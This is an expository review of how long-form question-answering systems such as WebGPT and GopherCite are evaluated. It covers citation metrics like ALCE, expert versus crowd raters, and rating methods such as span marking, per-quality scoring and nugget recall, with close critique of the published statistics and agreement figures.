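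The 56% has its own bias, because the system chose each answer from 64 attempts, using a model that predicted how people following this same rating procedure would vote. The contractors wrote only one answer per question. The system may have won partly because it was better at meeting the procedure's criteria. Nakano and colleagues found it only about as good as the contractors on factual accuracy.

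The increase from 23% to 69% is also a poor measure of what references and human feedback added, because the models differed in size and were compared with different human answers. WebGPT's largest model has 175 billion parameters, about 360 times as many as the 2021 generator. Krishna and colleagues compared their model's answers with the longest answer in each thread, while Nakano and colleagues used the one with the most votes.

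### GopherCite's two questions

GopherCite is built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had GopherCite pass the question to Google Search, read the results, and write an answer followed by a single quotation. The software lets the model quote only text that appears word for word in the page.

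Raters judged separately whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. A plausible answer would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. A supported answer has a quotation that is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. Raters could use only what was on the screen, which showed the title and quotation but not the page's web address.

Raters can find an answer plausible but not supported by its quote, or the reverse. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing the same claim. Raters marked this supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why. When asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a precise date but quoted a verse with no date in it, so the answer was plausible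 but not supported.

Menick and colleagues were strict about who rated their training data. In the first round, 100 crowdworkers rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only the 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, on both questions and on overall preference, could continue. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113. This filter removes careless raters, but it also removes careful ones who disagree with the researchers, so high agreement within the pool partly results from how the researchers chose it.

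For the ELI5 test, the researchers recruited new raters, screened them with four easy examples, and took the majority verdict of up to six people per answer. These raters judged 67% of the best system's answers both plausible and supported, with a 90% interval of 60% to 74%. The best baseline, Gopher without further training and with a quotation attached by word matching, reached 42%. When the system declined the 30% of questions on which its reward model scored its answers lowest, raters judged more than 80% of its remaining answers plausible and supported.

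These figures cover only 121 questions, from a set that Menick and colleagues filtered heavily. They kept questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and dropped those whose search results led back to the subreddit or whose answer was unusually long or short. They note that such questions are better posed and more likely to have an answer that a source can support.

They also compared GopherCite's answers with the linked Reddit answers, after merging each answer and its quotation into one text. The next table shows this result with the two earlier ones.

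| System | Preferred to the Reddit answer | Which Reddit answer | How the system's answer appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 system | 23% | Longest in the thread | Plain text |
| WebGPT | 69% | Most votes | Citations removed |
| GopherCite | 43% | Most votes, with a link | Quotation merged into the text |

Menick and colleagues warn against comparing their 43% with WebGPT's 69%, because the questions and raters were different. They also report that raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content. One rater found it hard to say which answer was more credible when both gave much the same information in different words. Quotations did not stop raters from relying on surface features when they had to make a single overall choice.

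### A supported claim can be false

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. Other raters, who compared the same answers with a list of correct and incorrect ones, judged only 22% truthful. The underlying Gopher model, without quotations, scored 31%, though it also avoided answering more questions.

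In some of these failures, GopherCite presented a slogan or a piece of fiction as fact. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew these answers were not literally true but marked them as supported. Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in requiring a quote. A web page is unlikely to state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something probably has nothing to quote in support of the true answer.

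WebGPT did better on the same test, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative, but it quoted unreliable pages. In one case it told the user that a wish can come true by the power of thought. In a small experiment with 60 questions, it seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed that a conspiracy theory or misconception was true.

Both teams worried about selective quotation. If raters see only the passages that the model chose, training rewards the model for choosing passages that convince them, even if most of the evidence points the other way. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. Both teams suggested debate as a possible fix, in which a second model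 looks for evidence against the first one's claims, but neither tested it.

Raters could also miss errors even with quotations to check against. WebGPT's mistakes on ELI5 were usually small errors in paraphrasing or combining its sources. Nakano and colleagues suspected that WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because their contractors found subtle fabrications hard to spot. They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead readers to trust it too much.

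Quotations also support some claims better than others. GopherCite could use only one quotation per answer, so it could not support an answer that combines several sources. A claim such as "no US president was ever an AI researcher" is easy to believe but hard to back with a single passage, because the evidence is spread over every president's biography.

### Scoring citations automatically

Both systems depended on paid raters and a commercial search engine, which made the results expensive to repeat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that replaces the raters with an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. ALCE includes 1,000 ELI5 questions and has become the usual way to test citations on them. The system being tested receives 100-word passages from a large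 collection of web pages and must cite them sentence by sentence.

Let $C$ be the passages that a sentence $s$ cites, and let $\phi(C,s)$ be 1 if the entailment model finds that they support the sentence and 0 if not. ALCE computes two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that cite at least one passage and have $\phi(C,s)=1$.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation $c$ fails if its sentence is unsupported, or if $c$ alone does not support the sentence and the other citations support it without $c$.

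Gao and colleagues dropped ROUGE-L as their main measure of correctness, for the reasons Krishna and colleagues had given. Returning the top search result word for word scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, close to ChatGPT's 20.6. They used claim recall instead, with three claims that a language model extracts from each Reddit answer. On this measure, the copied search result scored 3.0 and ChatGPT scored 12.0.

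| System on ELI5 | Claim recall | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT, best of 4 answers by citation recall | 11.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 18.3 | 48.5 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT without passages, citations added afterwards | 18.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

About half of the sentences from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support from the passages they cited. The last row is more relevant to the question the 2021 study raised, because ChatGPT covered more of the Reddit answer's claims when it saw no passages. A score based on the reference answer would again have favored the system that answered without the documents. Citation recall was 51.1 with passages and 15.5 without, a larger gap than ROUGE-L had ever shown.

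The low claim recall is partly a retrieval problem. The top five passages contained only 9.6% of the claims in the Reddit answers, and the top 100 contained 31.8%. ChatGPT's claim recall with five passages was 12.0%, which is more than those passages contained, so some of its claims probably came from memory. Citation recall counts such a claim as a failure if no cited passage supports it, even when the claim is true.

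Gao and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings and found a kappa of 0.70 for citation recall and 0.53 for citation precision. Agreement was lower on precision mainly because the entailment model cannot recognise partial support. Human and automatic scores ranked the systems in the same order. Choosing the best of four answers by citation recall raised the automatic score on the ELI5 sample by 10 points and the human score by 9, so the human ratings confirmed most of the gain.

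A system can still get a nearly perfect citation score without answering well. On another of ALCE's datasets, copying the top passage and citing it scored 99.4 for both citation recall and precision, and the problem showed up only in the separate scores for fluency and correctness. For ELI5, the correctness score, claim recall, is itself a weak measure. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), three people graded 75 ELI5 answers. Their grades had a correlation of 0.43 with claim recall, compared with 0.72 with GPT-4's grades.

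### Citation checking since 2024

Later work kept ALCE's questions and mostly changed the scoring. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines citation recall and precision into their harmonic mean. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers have also replaced the entailment model with a general language model and begun to check individual claims instead of sentences.

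Newer systems also get credit for declining to answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, split 1,000 ELI5 questions into 207 that the supplied documents can answer and 793 that they cannot, so a large part of the test is knowing when to refuse. Their system first maps each point it could make to the documents that support it, refuses if there are none, and then writes the answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 61 out of 100 for refusing at the right times, 43 for citations and 29 for correctness. GopherCite's 67%, by contrast, came from questions chosen to be easier to support.

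Results on how often citations support their claims vary widely with the subject and the system. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) summarises two studies. SourceCheckup, which examined medical answers, found that between 50% and 90% of citations were not fully supported. The more recent CiteEval found most citations correct, though a larger share of claims lacked complete support in longer answers.

The automatic judges are less dependable than ALCE's human check suggests. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight scorers against human labels of whether evidence supported a sentence. They measured how often a scorer ranks a supported sentence above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which only measures text similarity, scored 0.91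 on the long answers. Two other entailment models scored 0.72 and 0.85 on the same set, so the failure was specific to the first model. The study did not test ALCE's own entailment model, so it does not show how accurate that model is on newer systems. A language model prompted to act as judge did not have this drop, but it cost about 100 times as much, was not always the best scorer, and gave verdicts that varied between runs.

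*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that an entailment check can establish whether a source could support a claim, but not whether the source caused the model to make it. Even a perfect judge of support would miss this influence, which the random-document control measured. A model can write from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree. Such agreement is common enough to matter, since in Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiment the WebGPT passages supported 34% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote without seeing any documents. Menick and colleagues had already said that they did not try to ensure that GopherCite's quotation was the reason for its answer.

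*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tests a small research agent and illustrates what current scoring often measures. It counts a claim as supported if an entailment model gives at least a 50% probability that the claim follows from the source the agent cited. An agent can therefore score well while citing the wrong sources, so the researchers multiply this score by the share of the correct sources that the agent cited. They did not measure whether people would judge the answers correct.

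*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) directly tests whether a model can identify the information that influenced its answer. The model answers a question with several pieces of outside information available, then lists the ones it says it relied on. The researchers compare that list with the pieces that influenced the answer. They count an omission when the model leaves out a piece that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when it names one that did not. A reader who sees only the answer and its list of sources cannot detect either error.

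## Domain experts compared with crowd raters

The volunteers in the 2021 study said in interviews that people who knew the subjects would be better judges of correctness. Xu and colleagues, including Mohit Iyyer from the 2021 study, followed this up in 2023 by paying people with degrees in seven fields to compare long answers and explain every choice in writing. They compared these explanations with comments from WebGPT's contractors and concluded that experts care more about whether an answer is true and complete, while non-experts look more at surface features. Later studies partly support this conclusion, but the 2023 comparison was loose.

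### Thirteen experts and 140 pairs

Xu and colleagues recruited experts on Upwork, a freelancing site. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, and 13 of them met the requirements and were willing to continue. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it, for example as a teacher. They planned to have three experts per field but managed this only in biology and history.

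Each field had 20 questions, posted on Reddit between July and December 2021. The dates matter because the model under test, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, had training data up to June 2021 and might have memorised older threads. History questions came from a different subreddit, AskHistorians. For 75 questions, the experts compared a popular Reddit answer with one that the model wrote without any documents. For the other 65, they compared a popular Reddit answer with a less popular one.

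Experts had to pick one answer from each pair, with no ties allowed, then say whether the choice was hard and explain it in a paragraph. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and earned $3.25 for it, so all 260 judgments cost $845. At that price, the 780 votes needed to reliably detect a 55 to 45 preference would cost about $2,500, though finding enough suitable experts would probably be harder than paying them.

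The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Field | Experts | Model preferred to popular Reddit answer | Popular Reddit answer preferred to less popular one | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 16 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | – |
| Economics | 2 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | – |
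| Computing | 1 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | – |
| History | 3 | 11 of 45 | 12 of 15 | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report that experts preferred the model's answers 61.8% of the time. This figure averages the rates from seven fields equally, so ten law judgments by one person count as much as 45 history judgments by three people. Counting every judgment equally, experts preferred the model's answers in 78 of 145 cases, or 54%. If the two sets of answers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Excluding history, experts preferred the model's answers in 67 of 100 judgments.

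The model clearly lost only in history, where it received 24.4% of the votes. The human answers there averaged 356 words, compared with about 85 for the model's. AskHistorians also has stricter rules for answers than the ELI5 subreddit, so the result could reflect the subject, the answer length or the forum.

The comparisons between two human answers were meant as a sanity check, and experts preferred the one with more Reddit votes in 74 of 115 judgments (64%). The votes predicted the experts' choices better than chance, but not by much. ELI5 uses the same kind of vote to pick its reference answers.

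### How often the experts agreed

The kappas ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Three fields had only one expert and so have no kappa. Each kappa is based on only 20 pairs of answers, so the ranking of the fields is not very reliable. In economics, the two experts chose the same answer for about 14 of the 20 pairs, and two more matches would have raised the kappa from 0.40 to about 0.60. Overall, the kappas imply that two experts agreed about three-quarters of the time, while Xu and colleagues estimate 80%. WebGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time, though they could also declare ties.

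Xu and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts doesn't mean one of them judged badly. In their example, two physicists compared answers to a question about how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One answer compared sound to ocean waves that collide and combine. The first physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, and chose the other answer as more accurate. The second liked the comparison because it made the explanation easy to picture. Both points were valid, but each physicist could record only a single vote on the form.

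The experts may also have been influenced by length. They chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs, while the 2021 volunteers did so in 48% to 61% and WebGPT's contractors in 52% to 57%, depending on whether a human or a second model had written the other answer. The pairs were different in each case, and a longer answer is often more complete, but experts may still respond to surface features as non-experts can.

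### Fifty reasons from each group

Xu and colleagues examined 50 written reasons from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's contractors for choosing between a model's answer and a human one. They labeled each reason for nine qualities and noted which ones had decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of the 50 reasons and contractors in 20. Completeness was decisive for 12 experts and 6 contractors. Contractors were far more likely to decide on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups and was equally common in each. Xu and colleagues note that no earlier research on long answers had evaluated it.

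In one example, someone asked whether the body absorbs all blood clots, how it does so and whether location matters. The Reddit answer said that blood dissolves clots over time, and that its author, who has a clotting disorder, takes thinners to speed this up. The expert marked this down because thinners cannot break down a clot. The expert was right, since thinners keep a clot from growing while the body dissolves it. Many patients probably share the misconception, and it sounds more convincing from someone who takes the drug.

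The model's answer also had an error. It attributed the breakdown of clots to the body's "natural clotting mechanism", but that mechanism forms clots, and a separate process dissolves them. The expert didn't mention this in the published part of their reason, and may have missed it or read it as a slip of wording.

The example for completeness is weaker because the expert credited the model's answer for including a doubtful cause. The question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The model said that follicles on top are more sensitive to the hormone DHT and that hair at the sides gets less sun. The Reddit answer offered one theory, about tension in the scalp, and said the matter was unsettled. The expert chose the model's answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, but also wrote that 95% of cases are hereditary, which leaves little room for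 sunlight as a cause.

A contractor made a similar mistake when judging an answer with specific detail. When asked why the solar system is flat, WebGPT mentioned that Pluto's orbit is tilted "due to its low gravity and isolated orbit". The contractor praised the answer as useful, interesting and detailed, and called the shorter human answer too simple. Astronomers usually explain Pluto's tilt by the influence of Neptune, so the detail that made the answer look better was probably wrong.

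### Whether expertise made the difference

The experts judged answers that GPT-3 wrote without documents, while the contractors judged answers from WebGPT, which came with quotations. GPT-3 probably made more factual errors, so careful readers of its answers would have had more reason to mention accuracy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions differed.

The form also asked the experts to compare the answers, where relevant, on a list of points that included factual errors, with a quotation, an explanation and, if possible, a link. It also asked whether each answer covered every part of the question. Some of the 36 mentions of accuracy are therefore replies to a direct request. Comments were optional for WebGPT's contractors, who had often already rated the support for each claim separately, so they had less reason to mention accuracy again.

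The counts are even harder to compare because the experts' reasons averaged 174 words and the contractors' averaged 46. Length should affect the count of deciding factors less, but those numbers are small. If both groups cared equally about completeness, a gap as large as 12 to 6 would still occur about one time in five.

The two groups also meant different things by accuracy. Contractors had instructions to check whether the quotations supported a claim, whether or not it was true. One of them objected that an answer called pi bonds (a type of chemical bond) the weakest, when its sources only called them weaker than sigma bonds. This was a valid objection that required no knowledge of chemistry. Most of the contractors had a degree in some field, so they were not a typical crowd.

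Krishna and colleagues allowed the 2021 judges to search for information. Xu and colleagues mistakenly write that these judges, unlike their own experts, had no access to external information, though the appendix of their 2023 paper notes that searching was allowed. The more important difference was time. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair, the contractors about ten, and the 2021 volunteers about two. A computer science student with half an hour and a search engine would probably have found out about blood thinners.

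A cleaner design would give experts and crowd raters the same answers, form and amount of time. It could use the 2021 system's answers, which are public. Without such a test, nobody knows whether biologists and historians would prefer the answers written with relevant documents to those written with random ones.

### Different judges, same answers

Other studies did give the same answers to different judges. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found a gap between the errors reported by crowdworkers and those reported by experts, and this gap supports the 2023 conclusion about accuracy better than the 50 reasons do.

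In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared written case assessments by AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with those of the case's author, without knowing which was which. Overall, they preferred AMIE's 52.7% of the time. But residents, who are still in training, preferred AMIE's 67% of the time, fellows 55%, and consultants, the most senior, only 36%. All three groups would count as domain experts by the 2023 standard of a degree and some experience, so the study's result would have depended on which group it hired.

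The votes don't show who was right. Consultants may have noticed errors that residents missed, or simply preferred the way experienced colleagues write. When the same doctors rated each answer on five separate criteria, AMIE scored higher on all of them.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in 2023, so a lay vote on those answers could easily favor the less accurate ones. For Gemini, however, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With so few raters, either pattern could be due to chance.

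Laypeople can also disagree with one another far more than experts do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had clinically trained experts and laypeople rate how far AI replies soothed people seeking emotional support or reframed their problems. The experts agreed well, at 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of lay raters reached 0.27 and 0.26 on a closely related scale. The expert figures come from a small sample, and the one for reframing could plausibly be as low as 0.39, still above the lay figure.

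Experts can make mistakes even in their own specialties, so agreement between them does not guarantee that they are right. *DeepFact* (2026) had researchers with PhD-level expertise check claims in long AI-written reports. Each researcher proposed questions in an area where they had published as first author, then picked the reports they felt most confident about. They knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, which were claims whose verdicts were already known, and they judged 60.8% of these correctly. The reports were long and cited many sources, so experts would probably do better on an ELI5 answer. But the set-up was about as favorable as one could ask for, and much more careful than a $3.25 task on Upwork.

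Experts' agreement on overall preferences has also not risen since 2023. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of research reports, 40 times as many as Xu and colleagues, with three experts judging each pair. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, near the bottom of the 2023 range, and all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), and the larger number of pairs makes this difference between subjects more believable.

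Experts can agree much better than this on a narrower question. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators marked whether a research report met a single stated requirement fully, partly or not at all, and their kappa was 0.84 over 3,695 judgments. The reports and annotators differed from those in the other study, but the size of the gap suggests that the wording of the task affects agreement at least as much as the choice of judge. The expert's closeness to the exact topic also matters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators working near their specialty deferred to a model's verdict more readily than true specialists did.

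### Who judges long answers now

Xu and colleagues urged researchers to hire experts, and also found that none of 12 automatic metrics reliably matched human preferences. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025, of which 29% do not describe the raters. Of the papers that do, half used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. About a third of all the papers therefore claim expert judges, but there is no matching count from before 2023, so it is hard to say how much has changed.

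Papers also use the word "expert" for different kinds of people, and Mei and colleagues accepted each paper's own description. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), the expert judges were three of the paper's authors, who voted on 30 pairs that crowdworkers had found hard. *ReportLogic* (2026) chose 25 annotators for their experience with analytical writing, with a PhD-level researcher as adjudicator, and paid about $28 per comparison, almost nine times the 2023 rate. Skill at analysing arguments is useful, but it doesn't give annotators the subject knowledge to check, for example, a claim about what a blood thinner does.

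Researchers are using human judges of any kind less often, and language models now do much of the work instead. By Mei and colleagues' automated count, the share of papers on long generated texts at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference that included a human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025.

Votes from the general public remain the cheapest source of data. *LFQA-HP-1M* pools 1.3 million preferences, largely from Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset records a preference for the later comment, which had less time to collect votes. No voter had to compare the two. The pool also includes the 2023 expert judgments, but they are a tiny part of it.

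The researchers who built the dataset fitted a simple model to a sample of about 5,000 of these preferences to see which qualities predicted the winner. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while factual accuracy had almost none (0.05). Voters who can't check facts would be expected to give accuracy little weight, but the low figure may also reflect errors by the software that scored accuracy. The weight on completeness fits the 2023 account less well, because non-experts supplied most of these votes and, according to that account, care less about completeness.

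The older kind of evaluation is still in use. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, dated 23 November, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research reports. Three annotators with experience in assessing text, but no stated expertise in the subjects, ranked three reports for each of 100 queries by overall quality. One query was about how lending and investment between financial institutions relate to systemic risk. Reports in the training data ran to about 6,400 tokens, or perhaps 4,800 words. If the test reports were about as long, reading three would take about an hour at Brysbaert's average speed, and each annotator would need about 100 hours to read the whole set once, without checking any claims.

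The annotators ranked reports from the new training method above those from the standard one in 56% of comparisons, and above those from the untrained model in 60%. The published average ranks suggest a larger advantage, with 1.84 for the new method, 2.41 for the standard one and 2.72 for the untrained model. These can't all be right, because the average ranks of three reports in strict order must add up to 6, and these add up to 6.97. The win rates imply 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, which keeps the order but reduces the new method's lead over the standard one from 0.57 to 0.16.

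## Rating separate qualities instead of overall preference

An expert's single vote between two long answers doesn't show what the expert thought of either one. A judge has to weigh accuracy against completeness, clarity and perhaps length, and two judges can weigh these differently. In the 2023 expert study, one of two physicists rejected an answer for a flawed comparison that the other liked because it was easy to picture.

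### How two judges can agree on every quality and vote differently

Suppose two judges rate two answers to the question "What is fire?" from 1 to 5. They give identical ratings, but they care about different things.

| Quality | Answer A | Answer B | Weight for judge 1 | Weight for judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clarity | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
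| Weighted total for judge 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | | |
| Weighted total for judge 2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | | |

Judge 1 votes for A and judge 2 for B. If $a_q$ and $b_q$ are the ratings of the two answers on quality $q$, and $w_q$ is the weight a judge gives that quality, the judge prefers A whenever

$$\sum_q w_q (a_q - b_q) > 0$$

Real judges don't add up scores like this, but the same split in preferences arises whenever they care about different qualities. A kappa computed from these votes would count the pair as a disagreement, even though the judges agree on the qualities of each answer. If 70 of 100 judges had the second judge's priorities, B would win 70 to 30, and the count wouldn't show that all 100 found A more accurate.

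### Marking faulty spans

One alternative is to have judges mark the words that are wrong. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) did this for HaluQuestQA, a set of 698 questions from the ELI5 subreddit, posted between November 2022 and March 2023. Each question came with its top-voted Reddit answer and an answer of similar length by GPT-4. Three experts in each of seven fields, all with a degree in the subject, highlighted faulty passages, explained each fault in writing and chose the better answer. They sorted the faults into five types:

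- **Question misconception:** the question assumes something false. Someone asked how prisoners build muscle on terrible nutrition, and the expert objected that not every prison serves bad food.
- **Factuality:** a claim is wrong. An answer about nuclear weapons called uranium fairly rare, which it isn't.
- **Relevance:** a passage does nothing to answer the question.
- **Completeness:** the answer leaves out something it needs.
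- **References:** an example, analogy or link doesn't help. One expert called a comparison between internet traffic and the weight of posted letters "terrible".

The experts marked about 1,800 passages. Averaged over the five types, 35% were phrases, 40% whole sentences and 25% longer stretches. The GPT-4 and Reddit answers both did well on factuality and relevance and poorly on completeness and references. GPT-4 made up web links, and Reddit users went off topic. Asking only for an overall preference would have shown just that the experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time.

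In history they preferred it 91% of the time, although the 2023 experts had clearly favored the human answers in that field. GPT-4 is stronger than the model tested then, and this time the two answers were about equally long.

Marking spans records where a fault is but not how much it matters. The mistaken remark about uranium did little harm, because the same answer correctly said that a bomb needs a rare form of uranium. But Sachdeva and colleagues score an answer by the share of its sentences without a fault, so that remark counts as much as an error that ruins the explanation.

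The other weakness is that an omission has no location in the text. One answer explained copyright and trademark using a rock band's songs and logo, and the expert complained that it left out other creative works. The expert attached the complaint to an accurate sentence, which said that copyright protects content. Experts sometimes marked a whole answer as incomplete.

Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on about 15% of the questions with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. It averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law, but each field had only about 13 to 17 of these questions, so the differences between fields mean little. These figures cover only the experts' overall preferences, so they don't show whether two experts would mark the same words, which matters most for judging this method.

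The marks are useful for repairing answers. Sachdeva and colleagues trained one model to find incomplete sentences and had another rewrite the answers using its comments. Three annotators then compared the new versions with the originals for 50 ELI5 questions. They judged the new version more complete in 62% of pairs and equally complete in the other 19 pairs. They preferred it overall every time, so in those 19 pairs their preference depended on something other than completeness.

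### Judging each quality on its own

Raters can also judge each quality of an answer separately, as GopherCite's raters did for plausibility and support. They can judge the whole answer or one sentence at a time. Krishna and colleagues found in *LongEval* that raters agreed more on whether a summary was faithful to its source when they judged it in small units. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) later tested in *CQA-Eval* whether this also holds for other qualities.

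The study used 100 questions from patients, each with an answer by a doctor, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. Six physicians, three per answer, rated the answers for correctness, relevance and whether they mentioned risks. They rated each answer once as a whole and once by rating up to six of its sentences. The table shows the physicians' agreement, measured with a version of kappa, with two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

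| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters can usually spot a false claim from one sentence but need the rest of the answer to judge relevance. Agreement on risks was low either way, perhaps because raters have to notice what is missing from the answer.

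The high agreement on correctness doesn't show that the physicians noticed the same errors. Randolph's kappa, the version used here, assumes that raters who guess pick every option equally often. But the physicians rated almost everything correct, with average scores of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for the three sources. Two raters who each marked 97% of sentences correct at random would agree 94% of the time, and their Randolph's kappa would be about 0.9.

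The doctors' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters who saw the whole answer marked it down for being brief. If so, asking for a separate correctness score doesn't guarantee that raters judge only correctness, because their general impression of an answer can affect every score. Rating one sentence at a time seems to weaken this effect.

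Rating whole answers took an average of 239 seconds, and rating six sentences took 460. Rating only three of the six gave similar results in about half the time. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but a rater who sees three of six sentences has a 50% chance of missing a single false one.

Separate ratings can also reduce agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' written responses, human raters disagreed on most of the economics criteria but often agreed more closely on an overall score. Raters may have interpreted each criterion differently, and such differences can cancel out in a total.

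### Checking against a list of points

A third approach is to write down what a good answer must contain and have the rater check for each point. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), the method dates from an evaluation of "definition questions" more than twenty years ago at TREC, a yearly research competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe the current version. Language models extract the points, or "nuggets", from relevant documents and label each one vital or merely useful. In the most manual version, NIST's assessors edit the list and then judge whether an answer supports each point fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

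$$\text{strict vital recall} = \frac{\text{vital points the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital points}}$$

In their example, someone asks how sport affects society, and the answer gets these marks:

| Point | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is unequal and controversial | Vital | Full |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Partial |
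| Sport builds social cohesion | Useful | Full |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Useful | None |

Strict vital recall on these five points is one in three. Half credit for partial support would raise it to two in three, so the score depends on both the scoring rule and the rater's marks.

Raters need little knowledge of the subject, because whoever wrote the list of points has already decided what matters. This helps only if the list is good. An answer also loses nothing for false statements that aren't on the list, so the 2021 system's remarks about burning sand castles wouldn't lower its score if the rest of the answer covered the right points. TREC checks separately whether the cited documents support each sentence.

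A written criterion doesn't remove disagreement either. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, has physicians decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and two people saying yes that often at random would split on 35%. By this estimate kappa is a little under 0.4, no better than the agreement on overall preference in the 2023 study. Written criteria can work much better, as the kappa of 0.84 in *DRBench Pro* shows.

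Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest was specific to the case. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement more than replacing the raters would, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

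### The Allen Institute study

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, by Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, compared overall preference with separate ratings directly. They wanted to know whether people's judgments confirm the scores that a language model gives to long research reports. Their benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, has computer science questions from real users. Its LLM judge scores each report on four qualities and averages them:

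- Coverage, the share of required points that the report contains
- Relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims
- Citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, at about $31 an hour. In every task, an expert read three reports on one question and ranked them, with ties allowed. The three settings differed in how close the questions were to the expert's own work and in what else the expert had to rate.

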